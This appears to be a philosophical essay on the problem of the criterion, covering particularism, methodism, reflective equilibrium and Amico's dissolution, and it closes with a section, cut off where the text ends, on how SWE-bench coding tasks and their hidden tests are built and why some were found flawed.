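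Rescher could say that the observation is one more datum, which the astronomer accepts provisionally. But if it conflicts with a well-supported theory, the astronomer has to decide which to give up, and Rescher's method is to keep whichever fits best with everything else. According to McCain, Amico objects that this is a coherentist version of methodism. Rescher may begin with some other method, but he shows that it is correct by showing that all the pieces fit together, so he has assumed from the outset that coherence is the right criterion. McCain thinks Rescher might accept this, since Rescher believed that people could "meet and overcome" the problem but not solve it.

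Amico seems to be right, because Rescher requires the two cycles to dovetail before he counts a method as legitimate. But the assumption is a less serious problem for Rescher than the strict rule is for an empiricist. Someone who applies the strict rule can never find that it has wrongly excluded a belief about hands, because the rule also excludes any evidence about hands that might show this. Rescher's method does allow its user to find that a prediction has failed, as long as observations carry some weight before the method has approved them. Rescher concedes something to the particularists by allowing observations that weight.

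## Particularism in Moore and Chisholm

Rescher gave observations some weight before any method had approved them. Particularists go further and treat some observations as things people already know, which any theory of knowledge must fit. G. E. Moore is the usual example. Lemos's *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition* quotes a 1919 essay in which Moore considered theories of perception that imply people cannot know facts about external objects. He thought he could refute them by pointing to one such fact that people do know. "This, after all, you know, really is a finger," he wrote. He challenged any philosopher to argue against this claim without relying on a premise far less certain than the claim itself.

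### Moore's reversal

Suppose a skeptic argues from premises A, B and C to the conclusion D, that nobody knows this is a finger. If the argument is valid, anyone who accepts all three premises must accept D. But as Sider points out, a person can also reason in the other direction:

1. D is false.
2. Therefore A is false, or B is false, or C is false.

Validity means only that nobody can consistently accept all the premises and reject D. It doesn't determine whether to give up a premise or the rejection of D, and Moore gives up whichever he is least sure of. If someone is 99 percent sure that D is false, their doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 99 percent, so there must be a premise they are no more than 67 percent sure of. But someone who begins 99 percent sure of each premise must be at least 97 percent sure of D. The same logic applies to both people, but they start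 out sure of different things.

Moore used the reversal against Bertrand Russell, who held that Moore did not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore found four assumptions behind this view:

1. He does not know immediately, that is, without inference, that it is a pencil.
2. It does not follow from anything he does know immediately.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, his belief must rest on induction or analogy.
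4. Nothing that rests on induction or analogy is certain knowledge.

Moore agreed with the first three, so he had to reject the fourth. But he was surer that he knew about the pencil than of any of the four, and he thought it would be irrational to feel otherwise.

Moore can reject the skeptic's argument before finding its false premise, just as readers could reject the algebraic "proof" that 2 = 1 before finding the bad step. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whom Chisholm also counts as a particularist, made the same point about a traveler whose road ends in a coal pit. Reid wrote that it takes "no great judgment" to know that the traveler has gone wrong, and added that it may not take much to find out what misled him. The second claim seems optimistic when applied to skepticism, because philosophers still disagree about which of the skeptic's premises is false, even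 though mathematicians agree on what is wrong with the algebra.

Moore once held that he knew immediately that the pencil existed, but he later agreed with Russell that this knowledge was not immediate. He was therefore wrong at some point about how he knew it, but Lemos thinks he knew the pencil existed all along. If so, a person can know something while holding a false theory of how they know it.

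### From known cases to a criterion

Moore may not have wanted a criterion. Anderson (2021), in *G. E. Moore and the Problem of the Criterion*, argues that Moore answered Chisholm's question A, about what we know, and refused to address question B. When critics asked for a general account of how anyone could prove claims like "here is a hand", Moore said he did not believe there could be one. This is weaker evidence than Anderson suggests, because Moore thought people know many things they cannot prove, and a criterion of knowledge need not be a method of proof. Still, Chisholm seems to have added the second half of particularism, in which the cases lead to a criterion.

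Chisholm starts with what people now see, hear and feel, and with what they remember. He thinks they can know such things without applying any test, and he cites Spinoza's remark that knowing does not require knowing that one knows. The fact that people have hallucinations does not show that anyone's senses are deceiving them right now. From these cases of knowledge, Chisholm arrives at a principle he finds in St. Augustine, that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them. The exceptions come from cases that only appear to be knowledge. For example, someone who seems to remember being drugged or hypnotized has a reason to doubt what they seem to see on that occasion. Chisholm's criterion is therefore that people should trust their senses and memory unless something about the occasion gives them a positive reason for doubt.

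He also tried to state this exactly. In his first version for perception, if it is evident to a person that she thinks she perceives a thing to have some property, then it is evident to her that the thing has it. "Evident" is his term for the level of support that knowledge requires. Chisholm holds that thinking one perceives something is a "self-presenting" state, meaning that if a person is in it, it is evident to her that she is. The principle therefore takes a person from a fact about her own mind to a fact about the world. The matching principle for memory is weaker because it makes the remembered event only "beyond reasonable doubt", meaning that believing in it is preferable to suspending judgment.

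Chisholm considered both versions much too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* shows why, using a similar principle from his 1966 textbook. A man who knows he has taken a hallucinogenic drug believes that he is perceiving a unicorn. The principle implies that it is evident to him that there is a unicorn. This is plainly wrong, so the principle must also require that nothing in the wider situation overrides the appearance. Chisholm made so many repairs like this that a humorous dictionary of philosophy defines the verb "to chisholm" as making repeated small alterations to a definition.

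Someone might ask why trust should be the default. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains that, for Chisholm, people have two intellectual duties: to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. It compares them to advising a gambler to win many bets and lose few. A person who believed nothing would lose no bets but also win none. It is sensible to suspend judgment about a small furry animal too far away to identify, but a person who did this about everything would neglect the duty to believe what is true. This is a good argument against doubting everything, but it does not show how much risk of error to accept. A more cautious person might still want some evidence that a faculty is reliable before trusting it.

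Chisholm's skeptic asks why people who can already pick out the good apples need a method. Sankey (2009), in *Witchcraft, Relativism and the Problem of the Criterion*, says that criteria are for contentious cases. People can use the clear cases to work out a rule and then apply it where they are unsure.

The repairs raise a difficulty, because Chisholm thought that adequate criteria are necessary truths, which people can know by reflection and with certainty. It is hard to see how a hallucinated unicorn could count against such a truth. Greco, in *Common Sense*, a review of Lemos's 2004 book of the same name, reports Lemos's solution that what people know by reflection can be less than certain, and that other considerations can defeat it. This fits Chisholm's practice better than his own view does, since his principles often seemed right until somebody thought of a counterexample.

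### Whether begging the question matters

Chisholm admitted to begging the question but denied that this makes the skeptic right, because skepticism has no more to recommend it than particularism or methodism. His only support for particularism was the fact that we do know many things. As McCain says, this seems to repeat the particularist's assumption without defending it. In 1988 Robert Amico called Chisholm's solution unacceptable. He objected to Chisholm's case against methodism and argued that Chisholm had given no good reason to reject skepticism or to prefer particularism.

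In the same year, Chisholm answered that particularism is better because a particularist can give a reasonable account of knowledge, while methodists and skeptics cannot make progress in epistemology. He also denied offering a solution, because "the problem of the criterion has no solution".

This makes particularism the best of three bad options, though the ranking depends on what counts as progress. A skeptic, who thinks nobody has knowledge, would not count a careful account of it as progress. But the answer gives people who want an account of knowledge and have not yet chosen a starting point a reason to choose particularism. The unicorn case led Chisholm to a better principle, whereas a strict empiricist could not have used any case to improve the empiricist rule. And if Chisholm is right about the circle, no position can meet Amico's demand for independent reasons.

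McCain thinks particularists have a deeper problem than failing to persuade their opponents. He argues that their starting cases are unsupported assumptions, and that if particularists give reasons for these cases, they are no longer starting from them. Lemos would deny that the cases are assumptions, because on his view people know them immediately and so need no argument for them. He expects critics to say that this begs the question again, and he makes three points in reply.

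He first compares two claims, "I know I have a body" and "all knowledge of external things requires proof", and finds the second less reasonable to believe. This repeats Moore's comparison, and it will persuade the many people who agree that the second claim is weaker.

Lemos also asks why anyone should set aside what they know because somebody disagrees. To know that there is a disagreement, they must already know that there are other people who think and have bodies. This is a good answer to an actual opponent, but people can also raise the doubt without knowing of anyone who disagrees.

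His third point comes from Reid. The critics accept reason and introspection without proof, so they have no good grounds for treating perception and memory differently. Reid wrote that reason and perception "both came out of the same shop". But Chisholm's definitions suggest a difference between introspection and perception. Whenever a person seems to see a doorknob, it is evident to her that she seems to see one, but the doorknob may not be there. This helps the critic justify favoring introspection over perception. It helps less with reason, which also leads to mistakes, as the algebraic trick shows.

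Other critics object to how particularists defend the faculties. They say that nobody has a good reason to think perception and memory produce knowledge without an argument for their reliability that doesn't use them. Lemos lists Laurence BonJour and Richard Fumerton among those who consider circular arguments for a faculty's reliability worthless, and William Alston and himself among those who think they can be acceptable.

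Lemos follows Reid in saying that people at first trust their senses by instinct, much as children believe what others tell them. This trust may be justified simply because the senses are reliable, and experience can strengthen it later. For example, a person who has often walked home by sight and memory can reason that she would not have found her way if they were unreliable. This is a better check than Roxanne's check of her gas gauge, which would have given the same result if the gauge had been stuck on "full". However, the walker still has to recognize her house by sight and memory, so her check is not fully independent.

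Greco reports that Lemos, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, also accepts a shorter argument: I know that here is a hand, I could know this only if my perception were reliable, so my perception is reliable. This argument seems much closer to Roxanne's procedure, because someone with unreliable perception could reason the same way with the same confidence.

### The oracle's known cases

A community with a very different list of known cases could reason the way Moore and Chisholm do. Sankey discusses the Azande, an African people whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the Sudan. To find out whether a witch had caused a misfortune, they gave a chicken a poison called *benge*, asked the oracle questions and took the bird's reaction as the answer. On legal matters they might poison a second chicken and phrase the questions so that consistent answers required one bird to die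 and the other to survive.

A particularist among the Azande could begin with "the oracle has shown that a witch spoiled these crops" and reject any theory that implies otherwise. From many such cases he could derive the principle that people should trust the oracle unless they have a positive reason for doubt. He could even name such reasons, since the Azande sometimes blamed a wrong answer on witchcraft that had corrupted the oracle's poison.

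Relativists about knowledge conclude that neither community is better justified than the other. In Sankey's account, they borrow Sextus's regress, circle and bare assumption. If nobody can justify a criterion, no criterion is better justified than any other, and people can justify a belief only by the criteria their own community happens to use. Sankey admits that Chisholm's answer to the skeptic does not yet address this argument, because begging the question in favor of our own criteria does not show that anyone else's are wrong.

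His reply is to test the oracle on matters where people can observe the outcome. The Azande also asked it about adultery, sickness, where to build a house and how to end a drought. People could check many of its answers against eyewitness reports or what happened next. A poor record on these questions would give them reason to doubt it about witchcraft, and a good record would give them some reason to trust it. Galileo defended his telescope in a similar way. Before relying on it for things nobody could inspect directly, he pointed it at distant buildings and at ships coming into harbor, whose details people could later check with their own eyes.

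This is still particularism, because the tester judges the criterion by known cases. It improves on Moore's appeal to his finger, because the two sides can choose cases they both accept. A believer in the oracle and a doubter can agree that the rain has come or that the house has fallen.

One objection is that the test imposes scientific standards on people who do not share them. The philosopher Peter Winch argued that the Azande did not treat what the oracle revealed as a hypothesis and used it mainly to decide how to act. Sankey replies that they consulted the oracle about crops, hunting and childbirth, where a wrong answer could have serious consequences, so they had their own reasons to care whether the oracle was right. He adds that no people could survive while ignoring observable outcomes altogether.

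I expect the harder cases to be those in which the Azande accept that the oracle was wrong and blame the poison. Chisholm's principle has a similar exception, since he can blame a false perception on drugs. But we can often find out whether a man took a drug without first finding out whether he saw a unicorn. If the only sign of corrupted poison is that the oracle was wrong, the exception would excuse the errors of an oracle that answered at random.

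### Knowing a thing and showing it

Even a good test may not convince someone who rejects its results. *Scepticism, Relativism and a Naturalistic Particularism*, a later paper by Sankey, argues that a position can be adequate without persuading an opponent who rejects its basic assumptions. Lemos makes a related distinction between knowing something and being able to show it by an argument. Suppose a woman says she knows that she is sitting at her computer, and a skeptic suggests that she is dreaming. Lemos thinks she needs to know that she is awake, which she can know immediately, but does not need to be able to show it. Moore similarly said that he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but could not prove it, because he could not say what all his evidence was.

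On this view, a question-begging argument can still be good. Sankey cites Lemos's claim that an argument is rationally conclusive if it is valid and its premises are known to be true, even if an opponent rejects them. Moore's reversal could then entitle him to reject one of the skeptic's premises without giving the skeptic any reason to agree.

Chisholm's problem can arise without an opponent, so solving it does not seem to require being able to convince a doubter. But it does require more than knowing that this is a hand. Spinoza may be right that people can know this without knowing that they know it. To use the hand as a starting case, however, they have to recognize it as something they know rather than merely believe. Otherwise they would not know which cases to examine for a criterion.

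Moore once claimed to know immediately both that a pencil existed and that he knew it existed. A particularist needs something like the second claim, which methodists say people cannot make without a criterion. The distinction between knowing and showing therefore answers the demand for a proof but leaves the methodist's objection unanswered.

In Sextus's version, which begins with a dispute, a case that only one side accepts will not help, however well that side knows it.

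### What makes a starting case good

Moore's reversal works only if people are surer of the case than of the premises against it, and not every case is as certain as his example of the finger. Moore held that an act is right if it has the best consequences, and he concluded that nobody can know whether a particular act is right, because nobody can know its long-term effects. Greco describes how Lemos turned Moore's method against this conclusion, arguing that we do know that some particular acts are right or wrong, so the theory about consequences must be false. Greco agrees. But Moore evidently did not feel as sure of these cases as he did of his finger, and someone who shares his theory could reasonably hesitate too.

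People can also be certain of something false. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that Moore *knew* the propositions on his list and said that they "stand fast" for people, like the hinges on which a door turns. Lemos thinks Moore did know them. If Wittgenstein is right, people's certainty explains why they do not question these propositions, but it is not evidence that the propositions are true.

Agreement provides some further support. Greco argues that judgments about particular cases at least have a chance of being reliable, because they are consistent and widely shared, while philosophical theories contradict one another. But the philosopher A. C. Ewing objected that if scientists had been forbidden to contradict common opinion, people would still believe in a flat earth. Lemos replies that common opinion has no authority just for being common. He argues that a theory is wrong if it conflicts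 with something people *know*, and many of the things they know are not widely believed, such as Moore's belief about his finger or Lemos's belief that he had coffee that morning. This reply is fair, but it means that we cannot tell which cases are known by counting supporters. Agreement is more useful as a starting point for the parties to a dispute.

A case is most helpful when people can check it in more than one way, and Chisholm's 1966 principles allow for this. Someone who sees a doorknob can also touch it and remember it from yesterday, and the resulting beliefs can support one another even though none logically implies the rest. Chisholm calls such a set of beliefs "concurrent" and counts a perceptual belief as better supported when it belongs to one.

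The checks have to be able to disagree, and it matters which errors they could reveal. The Azande were sensible to test a second chicken, because a batch of poison strong enough to kill every bird would have given contradictory answers. But if each bird had an even chance of dying regardless of the question, the two answers would still have agreed about half the time. Even an oracle that always gave consistent answers could be wrong about the hunt, and people could find that out only by seeing what the hunters brought home.

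## Proposals to revise cases and rules together, or to drop the question

Moore gave up a premise rather than his belief about his finger, whereas a strict empiricist would do the opposite. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when someone may refuse to be swayed by an argument in which they can find no flaw, and when refusing is mere dogmatism. As Pickavance describes it, Kelly places people on a spectrum between particularism and methodism, roughly according to how often they side with verdicts on cases over general principles when the two conflict.

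Counting how often a person gives up a principle to keep a verdict about a case is a crude measure, because the count depends on which conflicts the person meets. Someone who has only tested weak principles against obvious cases will look like a particularist. It seems more useful to ask how sure people must be of a verdict before they will give up a particular principle that conflicts with it.

Kelly uses the spectrum against skeptics. He thinks they hold on to some strict principle about knowledge even after learning that it conflicts with a huge number of ordinary judgments. Philosophers do not treat principles this way elsewhere, he says. For example, many gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief after Edmund Gettier described cases that did not fit it. (Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but does not seem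 to know it.) Pickavance replies that philosophers also often keep a principle despite a conflicting case. The sentence "this sentence is false" seems to be both true and false, yet very few philosophers give up the law that nothing is both. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* also argues against Kelly's preference for cases.

The mixed record fits Kelly's spectrum well but weakens his criticism, since philosophers regularly do what the skeptic does and keep a principle over a conflicting judgment about a case. Pickavance still expects skeptical arguments to fail nearly every time, because their principles are less plausible than "I know I have hands".

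### Whether there are really two views

Pickavance claims, more radically, that particularism and methodism are the same view, so the spectrum has no ends. Methodists who claim to know that their method is correct start from supposed knowledge, as particularists do. He counts methodists who make no such claim as a kind of skeptic, because it is unclear how a premise that nobody may claim to know could support conclusions about what people know.

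A methodist could answer that they start with the method itself and claim to know it later. Pickavance responds by rewording Moore's claim about his hands as a policy and Locke's rule as a claim.

The rewording works, but the policy about hands still has no bearing on whether anyone knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, whereas Locke's rule, in either wording, yields a verdict on every belief. DePaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, had already noticed that the distinction collapses if "method" is used loosely enough. If any procedure counts, particularists have a method too, since they collect their verdicts on cases, generalize from them and apply the result to new cases. DePaul therefore reads the question about criteria more narrowly. He is writing about ethics, where a criterion has to pick out right actions by some property. A policy of defending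 one belief about one's hands would not qualify as a criterion in the corresponding sense.

Pickavance expects his opponents to appeal to the difference between particular and general claims, and he argues that nobody can define it. Suppose a claim is particular if a single state of affairs is enough to make it true. Then "introspection is a source of knowledge" counts as particular, although it is plainly general, because introspection's being a source of knowledge is enough to make it true. If we add that a particular claim must not require several states of affairs, then no claim is particular. Even "I have a son named Lyle" requires that 2 + 2 = 4, since that has to be so for anything to be true. Pickavance tries more elaborate definitions, which also fail.

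But he rejects each definition because it misclassifies a clear example. This is particularist reasoning, and it shows that he can tell particular claims from general ones without a definition. A rougher distinction also seems good enough for most purposes. Within a given set of items, a verdict concerns one item and a rule covers them all. "I know that introspection is a source of knowledge" is then a verdict on one of the things I claim to know, while "introspection is a source of knowledge" is a rule for beliefs that come from introspection. This dependence on the set is awkward for Chisholm, who wanted to sort all knowledge at once, but it causes no trouble when the set is fixed in advance, as with the answers to an exam.

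Even if Pickavance is right, two people could write down the same list, containing both "I know I have hands" and "people know only what they are certain of", and find that they cannot keep both. One might then drop the principle while the other drops the claim about hands. Rewording their views would not remove this difference, and Pickavance's own single view allows for it, because its followers weigh conflicting claims against each other. They could also decide each conflict separately, without giving cases or principles a standing advantage.

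### How mutual adjustment works

In reflective equilibrium, people revise cases and rules together. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in 1955. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the method and used it to work out principles of justice. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that relevant argument and theory should guide these adjustments. Philosophers use the method constantly, but Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, find that very few have tried to develop it in detail.

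Rawls admitted only "considered" judgments to the process, meaning those made by someone who is well enough informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The philosopher David Lewis admitted any opinion, because he thought intuitions and philosophical theories were both just opinions. On either view, a judgment can be about one case or a broad principle. DePaul points out that Rawls's first version, from 1951, started only from particular judgments and so was a form of particularism.

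Suppose a woman has bought one of the ten million tickets in a lottery with a single prize. Her ticket is in fact going to lose. She begins with these commitments, the last three of which come from a puzzle that Pickavance discusses:

1. People know any truth that their evidence makes at least 99.9 percent probable.
2. She does not know that her ticket will lose.
3. She knows that she will not be able to afford a trip to France next summer.
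4. People can extend their knowledge by competent deduction from what they know.

The probability that her ticket will lose is far above 99.9 percent, so commitment 1 implies that she knows it will lose, which contradicts commitment 2. She is surer of the case than of the principle, so she revises the principle to require some evidence besides the odds, such as seeing or remembering something.

Her belief about France rests on her salary and her bank balance, so it satisfies the revised principle. But she also knows that the prize would pay for the trip. If she knows that she cannot afford the trip, she can deduce that she will not win, and by commitment 4 she would then know that her ticket will lose. This again conflicts with commitment 2. She is surer of 2 and 4 than of 3, so this time she revises her judgment about the case. She stops saying that she knows she cannot afford France and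 says that she very likely cannot.

Her commitments are now consistent, but she has given up more than she may have expected. As Pickavance notes, someone who gives up the claim about France must give up the same claim about Italy, and about almost everything else the prize would buy. When she sees this, she might prefer to remove the conflict another way, either by restoring commitment 3 and dropping the principle about deduction, or by accepting that she knew her ticket would lose.

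Critics object that reflective equilibrium cannot tell people what to believe if it has several possible results. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) resolve conflicts between claims by how strongly each seems true. If a claim seems true with a strength of 0.8 and its denial with a strength of 0.6, the person should give up the denial, other things being equal. Ellis and McBrayer concede that the choice is arbitrary when two conflicting claims are equally strong and fit equally well with everything else.

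The proposal works only if convictions stay about equally strong from one day to the next, and they may not. Knight cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers gave different judgments depending on the order and wording of the examples. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. The woman's final position might therefore depend on whether someone asked her about the lottery or about France first. Defenders reply that she can treat the study as more evidence and discount judgments that are sensitive to order. This is reasonable for a bias she has learned about.

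A set of beliefs may be consistent and still be wrong. Ellis and McBrayer call this the garbage-in, garbage-out objection, and give the example of a committed racist who feeds all his racist views into the process. They reply that people should start with what seems true to them, because they have some reason to believe it until they find a reason for doubt. This gives the method a starting point, but the racist's views seem true to him as well. Wide reflective equilibrium might help him, because it requires people to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other subjects, whereas in narrow reflective equilibrium they only smooth out irregularities in what they already think. Knight admits that someone with an absolute commitment to killing at random might finish the process with that commitment intact, and compares him to a scientist who will not give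 up creationism whatever the findings.

The background theories help only if people have separate grounds for them. In Knight's example, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. To support this conviction, he adopts the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. Citing that theory then gives the conviction no additional support. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, therefore required the background theories to rest partly on judgments other than the ones they are meant to support. DePaul thought this rule unnecessary, since anyone who invented theories to support their convictions would not be following the method. But people can do this without noticing, and a rule might help them catch it.

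### What each version assumes against the skeptic

Paul Moser, Andrew Cling, Michael DePaul and Earl Conee have each used some form of mutual adjustment to answer the skeptic about the criterion. McCain compares their positions on the skeptic's two assumptions, and the table follows his account.

| Proposal | Starting material | Does either question have an independent answer? | If not, can people still answer them? |
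| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moser | Revisable judgments about particular cases | Yes, the question about cases | Does not arise |
| Cling, in 1994 | Beliefs about cases and beliefs about criteria | No | Yes |
| DePaul | Beliefs about cases and beliefs about criteria | Takes no position | Yes |
| Conee | What seems true about cases and about criteria | Takes no position | Takes no position |

Moser defends a particularism in which the starting cases can change. He derives criteria from his considered judgments, then revises both until they form the best explanatory picture he can find. He argues that this does not beg the question against skeptics, because "I know I have hands" might be one of the judgments he ends up rejecting. McCain thinks this is a reply to a skeptic who lets people begin theorizing and expects them to find that they know very little. The skeptic about the criterion instead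 says that they have no way to begin, and will ask where Moser got his initial judgments even if he is willing to revise them.

Ernest Sosa's view is similar but has two levels of knowledge. People begin with "animal knowledge", which comes from reliable faculties. They use it to work out why those faculties are reliable, and so gain "reflective knowledge" as well.

Cling and DePaul begin with beliefs about both cases and rules, and give neither priority. In 1994 Cling agreed with the skeptic that neither of the problem's two questions has an independent answer, but held that people could answer them together. McCain objects that this begs the question against particularists and methodists, who each think that one of the questions has an independent answer. Cling later gave up the position and moved toward skepticism.

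DePaul avoids this objection because he does not say whether the questions are independent. He starts with whatever people believe about cases and criteria, and lets them find out whether one question depends on the other. But starting with beliefs about which propositions are true assumes that people already have some answer, which the skeptic denies. McCain suggests that this may be why, in 2009, DePaul agreed with Chisholm that every response begs the question. DePaul had already written in a note in 1988 that he did not claim to escape Chisholm's point. He was arguing that mutual adjustment was more promising than its rivals, which is a claim about how to make progress and does not depend on the skeptic accepting it.

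Conee tries to start with how things seem rather than with beliefs, a view he calls Applied Evidentialism. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows that it is straight, so a person can have the appearance without the belief. People who start only with appearances have not yet answered either question. They also have not assumed that the skeptic is wrong, because after enough reflection it might seem best to them to suspend judgment about everything. McCain concludes that Conee's view does not appear to beg the question against anyone.

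This seems too generous as far as the ancient skeptics are concerned. Sextus also went by appearances, but he would not grant that the taste of honey gives anyone a reason to think it is sweet by nature. Conee needs appearances to count as evidence about how things are, because otherwise adjusting them would only make them more consistent with one another.

Ellis and McBrayer face the same difficulty because they rely on phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to a person, the person has some justification for believing it. They acknowledge that their defense of reflective equilibrium is only as good as the reasons for this view. The philosopher Michael Huemer supports the view by arguing that people base all their beliefs on how things seem, so if any beliefs are justified, appearances justify them. A skeptic can accept this and say that no beliefs are justified. Conee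 therefore has the advantage of assuming less than Moser or DePaul, but he still assumes something that Sextus would dispute.

### Whether mutual adjustment is a form of methodism

Anyone who adjusts cases and principles until they fit appears to be using a criterion, namely that the best set of commitments is the one that fits together best. Amico makes this objection to Rescher, and it could also be raised against the other three proposals. McCain rejects it for Cling and DePaul, because they begin with particular beliefs and particular criteria and then balance them, without starting from a rule that people should do so.

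McCain and Rowley (2014), in *Pick Your Poison*, defend Conee by arguing that people can adjust their commitments to each other without believing that this is a good method, or noticing that it is a method. Similarly, a driver who never goes faster than 50 miles an hour acts in accordance with a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit even if she has never heard of it. A methodist has to start by accepting a criterion, but someone who follows Conee's procedure may have no view about it, or may find it plausible and weigh that appearance along with the others.

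The comparison shows that people can begin using the procedure without endorsing it, and most of them probably do. The woman with the lottery ticket was thinking about what she knew, not about reflective equilibrium. The comparison helps less with someone who recommends the procedure as an answer to the problem of the criterion. Conee had to believe the procedure was good before he could recommend it, and a critic may ask why he believed that. The driver is in a similar position if a passenger asks why she keeps below 50.

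Other critics make the opposite complaint, that reflective equilibrium is too empty to count as a method. If they point out that emotion distorts moral judgments, its defenders agree and add this to the beliefs they are adjusting. Peter Singer called the method "close to vacuous" for this reason. Knight quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who accepts most of the charge. But Scanlon replies that the method does exclude the idea that people can pick out one class of judgments or principles beforehand as justified on some other basis, and the idea that they should leave out any class of considered judgments.

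Scanlon's reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it also shows that reflective equilibrium is less neutral than McCain suggests. Moore thought he knew about his finger before weighing any theories, and a strict methodist says something similar about a rule. On Scanlon's description, people who use reflective equilibrium treat both the judgment and the rule as open to revision. They may have good reasons, since attractive rules and judgments that seemed as certain as Moore's have turned out to be wrong. But particularists and methodists could each object that they already know what the method treats as revisable.

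### The price of avoiding a question-begging start

McCain and Rowley think that each of Chisholm's three responses begs the question and that Conee's does not, but they accept that some circular support must then be legitimate. People who follow Conee need good reasons for the beliefs they end up with before they have any reason to think that mutual adjustment is a good method. One of those beliefs may be that mutual adjustment is a good method, in which case they would have used the method to support itself.

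Philosophers call this rule-circularity. The reasoner uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is sound, though that conclusion is not among the premises. The standard example is the argument that people can rely on past experience because relying on it has worked so far. McCain lists R. B. Braithwaite, James Van Cleve, Conee and Sosa among those who consider some arguments of this kind harmless. Cling considers them vicious, as does Jonathan Vogel, who invented the example of Roxanne and her gas gauge.

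Unlike Roxanne's procedure, mutual adjustment can fail its own test. Roxanne took both the reading and the level of the tank from the gauge, so she could never have recorded a mismatch. A person who adjusts her commitments might conclude that the method works badly, for example if she noticed that she reached a different equilibrium every time she thought about the same subject.

That is only slight reassurance. One of the Azande could ask the poison oracle whether it was reliable, and the bird might die or survive, so the oracle could fail its own test too. If it passed, a doubter would have gained very little and would still want to see what the hunters brought home. People who apply reflective equilibrium to one subject can often make an outside check of this kind. Someone who settles on a rule for judging weather forecasts, for example, can then look out of the window. In its widest form,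 however, the method takes in everything a person finds plausible, including what she sees through the window, so no independent check remains.

Ellis and McBrayer reply that no alternative does any better. They cite William Alston's argument that people can defend a way of forming beliefs only by relying on that same way or on another, which needs its own defense. If he is right, anyone who wants to defend all their methods has to accept some circular support or leave the defense unfinished. Circular support is easier to accept if everyone who attempts such a defense faces this problem, but that does not show that it justifies their beliefs.

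### Amico's attempt to dissolve the problem

Robert Amico, whose objections to Chisholm and Rescher appeared earlier, thinks that all these proposals attempt something impossible and that people can stop worrying once they see this. His argument, as McCain reports it, depends on defining a philosophical problem as a question that observation alone cannot settle and that raises "rational doubt", meaning that the justified attitude toward any proposed answer is to withhold belief. A question can raise rational doubt for one person and not for another, so whether it is a problem depends on the person.

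The doubt can end when people find true statements that answer the question, which solves the problem, or when they realize that nobody can answer it adequately, which dissolves the problem. Amico's example of dissolving a problem is the question of how to make a circular square. People stop wondering how to make one once they understand why it cannot exist.

He treats the problem of the criterion in the same way. At first people are unsure how to answer its questions in a way they can justify to a skeptic. Then they notice that one response after another begs the question, and they see from the nature of the problem that any response would. Their doubt about how to justify an answer to the skeptic ends because they now know that nobody can.

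Sharon Ryan objected that Amico has agreed with the skeptic. Amico answered that the skeptic cannot justify the skeptical position to particularists or methodists either, so skepticism does not win. McCain is unconvinced, because the skeptic may have meant just that the questions have no acceptable answer. Amico goes further than Sextus in saying that there is no answer to find, since Sextus left the matter open.

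McCain adds that Amico has not shown that every response fails. Some responses came after Amico's book, including Conee's, which appeared eleven years later, in 2004. The charge of question-begging does not obviously apply to Conee, so Amico would need a separate argument that the circular support Conee relies on is worthless.

Cling's objection seems the most serious. He argues that the problem does not depend on a skeptic, because it arises from commitments that ordinary non-skeptics are inclined to accept. Each commitment looks plausible, but they cannot all be true. For instance, people are inclined to accept both halves of Chisholm's circle and also to think that they can tell which beliefs are true. On Cling's view, showing that the questions have no answer amounts to stating the problem clearly.

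Amico's example works because nobody needs a circular square, but people do need to decide which of their beliefs to rely on, even after learning that no decision will satisfy a skeptic. The woman in the lottery example has to make up her mind about next summer, and Amico gives her no reason to prefer one way of revising her commitments over another.

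## Coding benchmarks whose trusted tests proved wrong

People who evaluate AI systems also have to rely on something before they have answered every skeptic. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI systems that write software, relied on known cases. It collected problems that programmers had already solved in 12 open-source projects and used the accepted solutions as a guide to what a correct one must do. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had experts check the tasks and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported that many of those were flawed too and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later.

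### How a task is built and scored

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark's tasks are built. Each task pairs an issue from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with the fix that the project's maintainers later accepted. An issue is a report of a bug or a request for a change. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must then write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the original fix or the tests that will grade its work.

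The tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with what the developers expected. Some fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Others pass before and after the fix, and show whether a patch has broken something else. A patch has to pass all of them to count as a solution.

Each task therefore begins with one bad apple, the old code, and one good apple, the original fix. The tests separate these two, but they also have to sort every other patch anyone might write. Many tests would separate the old code from the original fix, including one that requires the function name used in that fix and one that tries only a single input.

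### Three reviewers for each task

OpenAI found tasks in the original benchmark that were nearly impossible to solve fairly. In one, the AI system is given a bug report about a function that ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the new code warns users that the setting is outdated, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the AI system cannot see.

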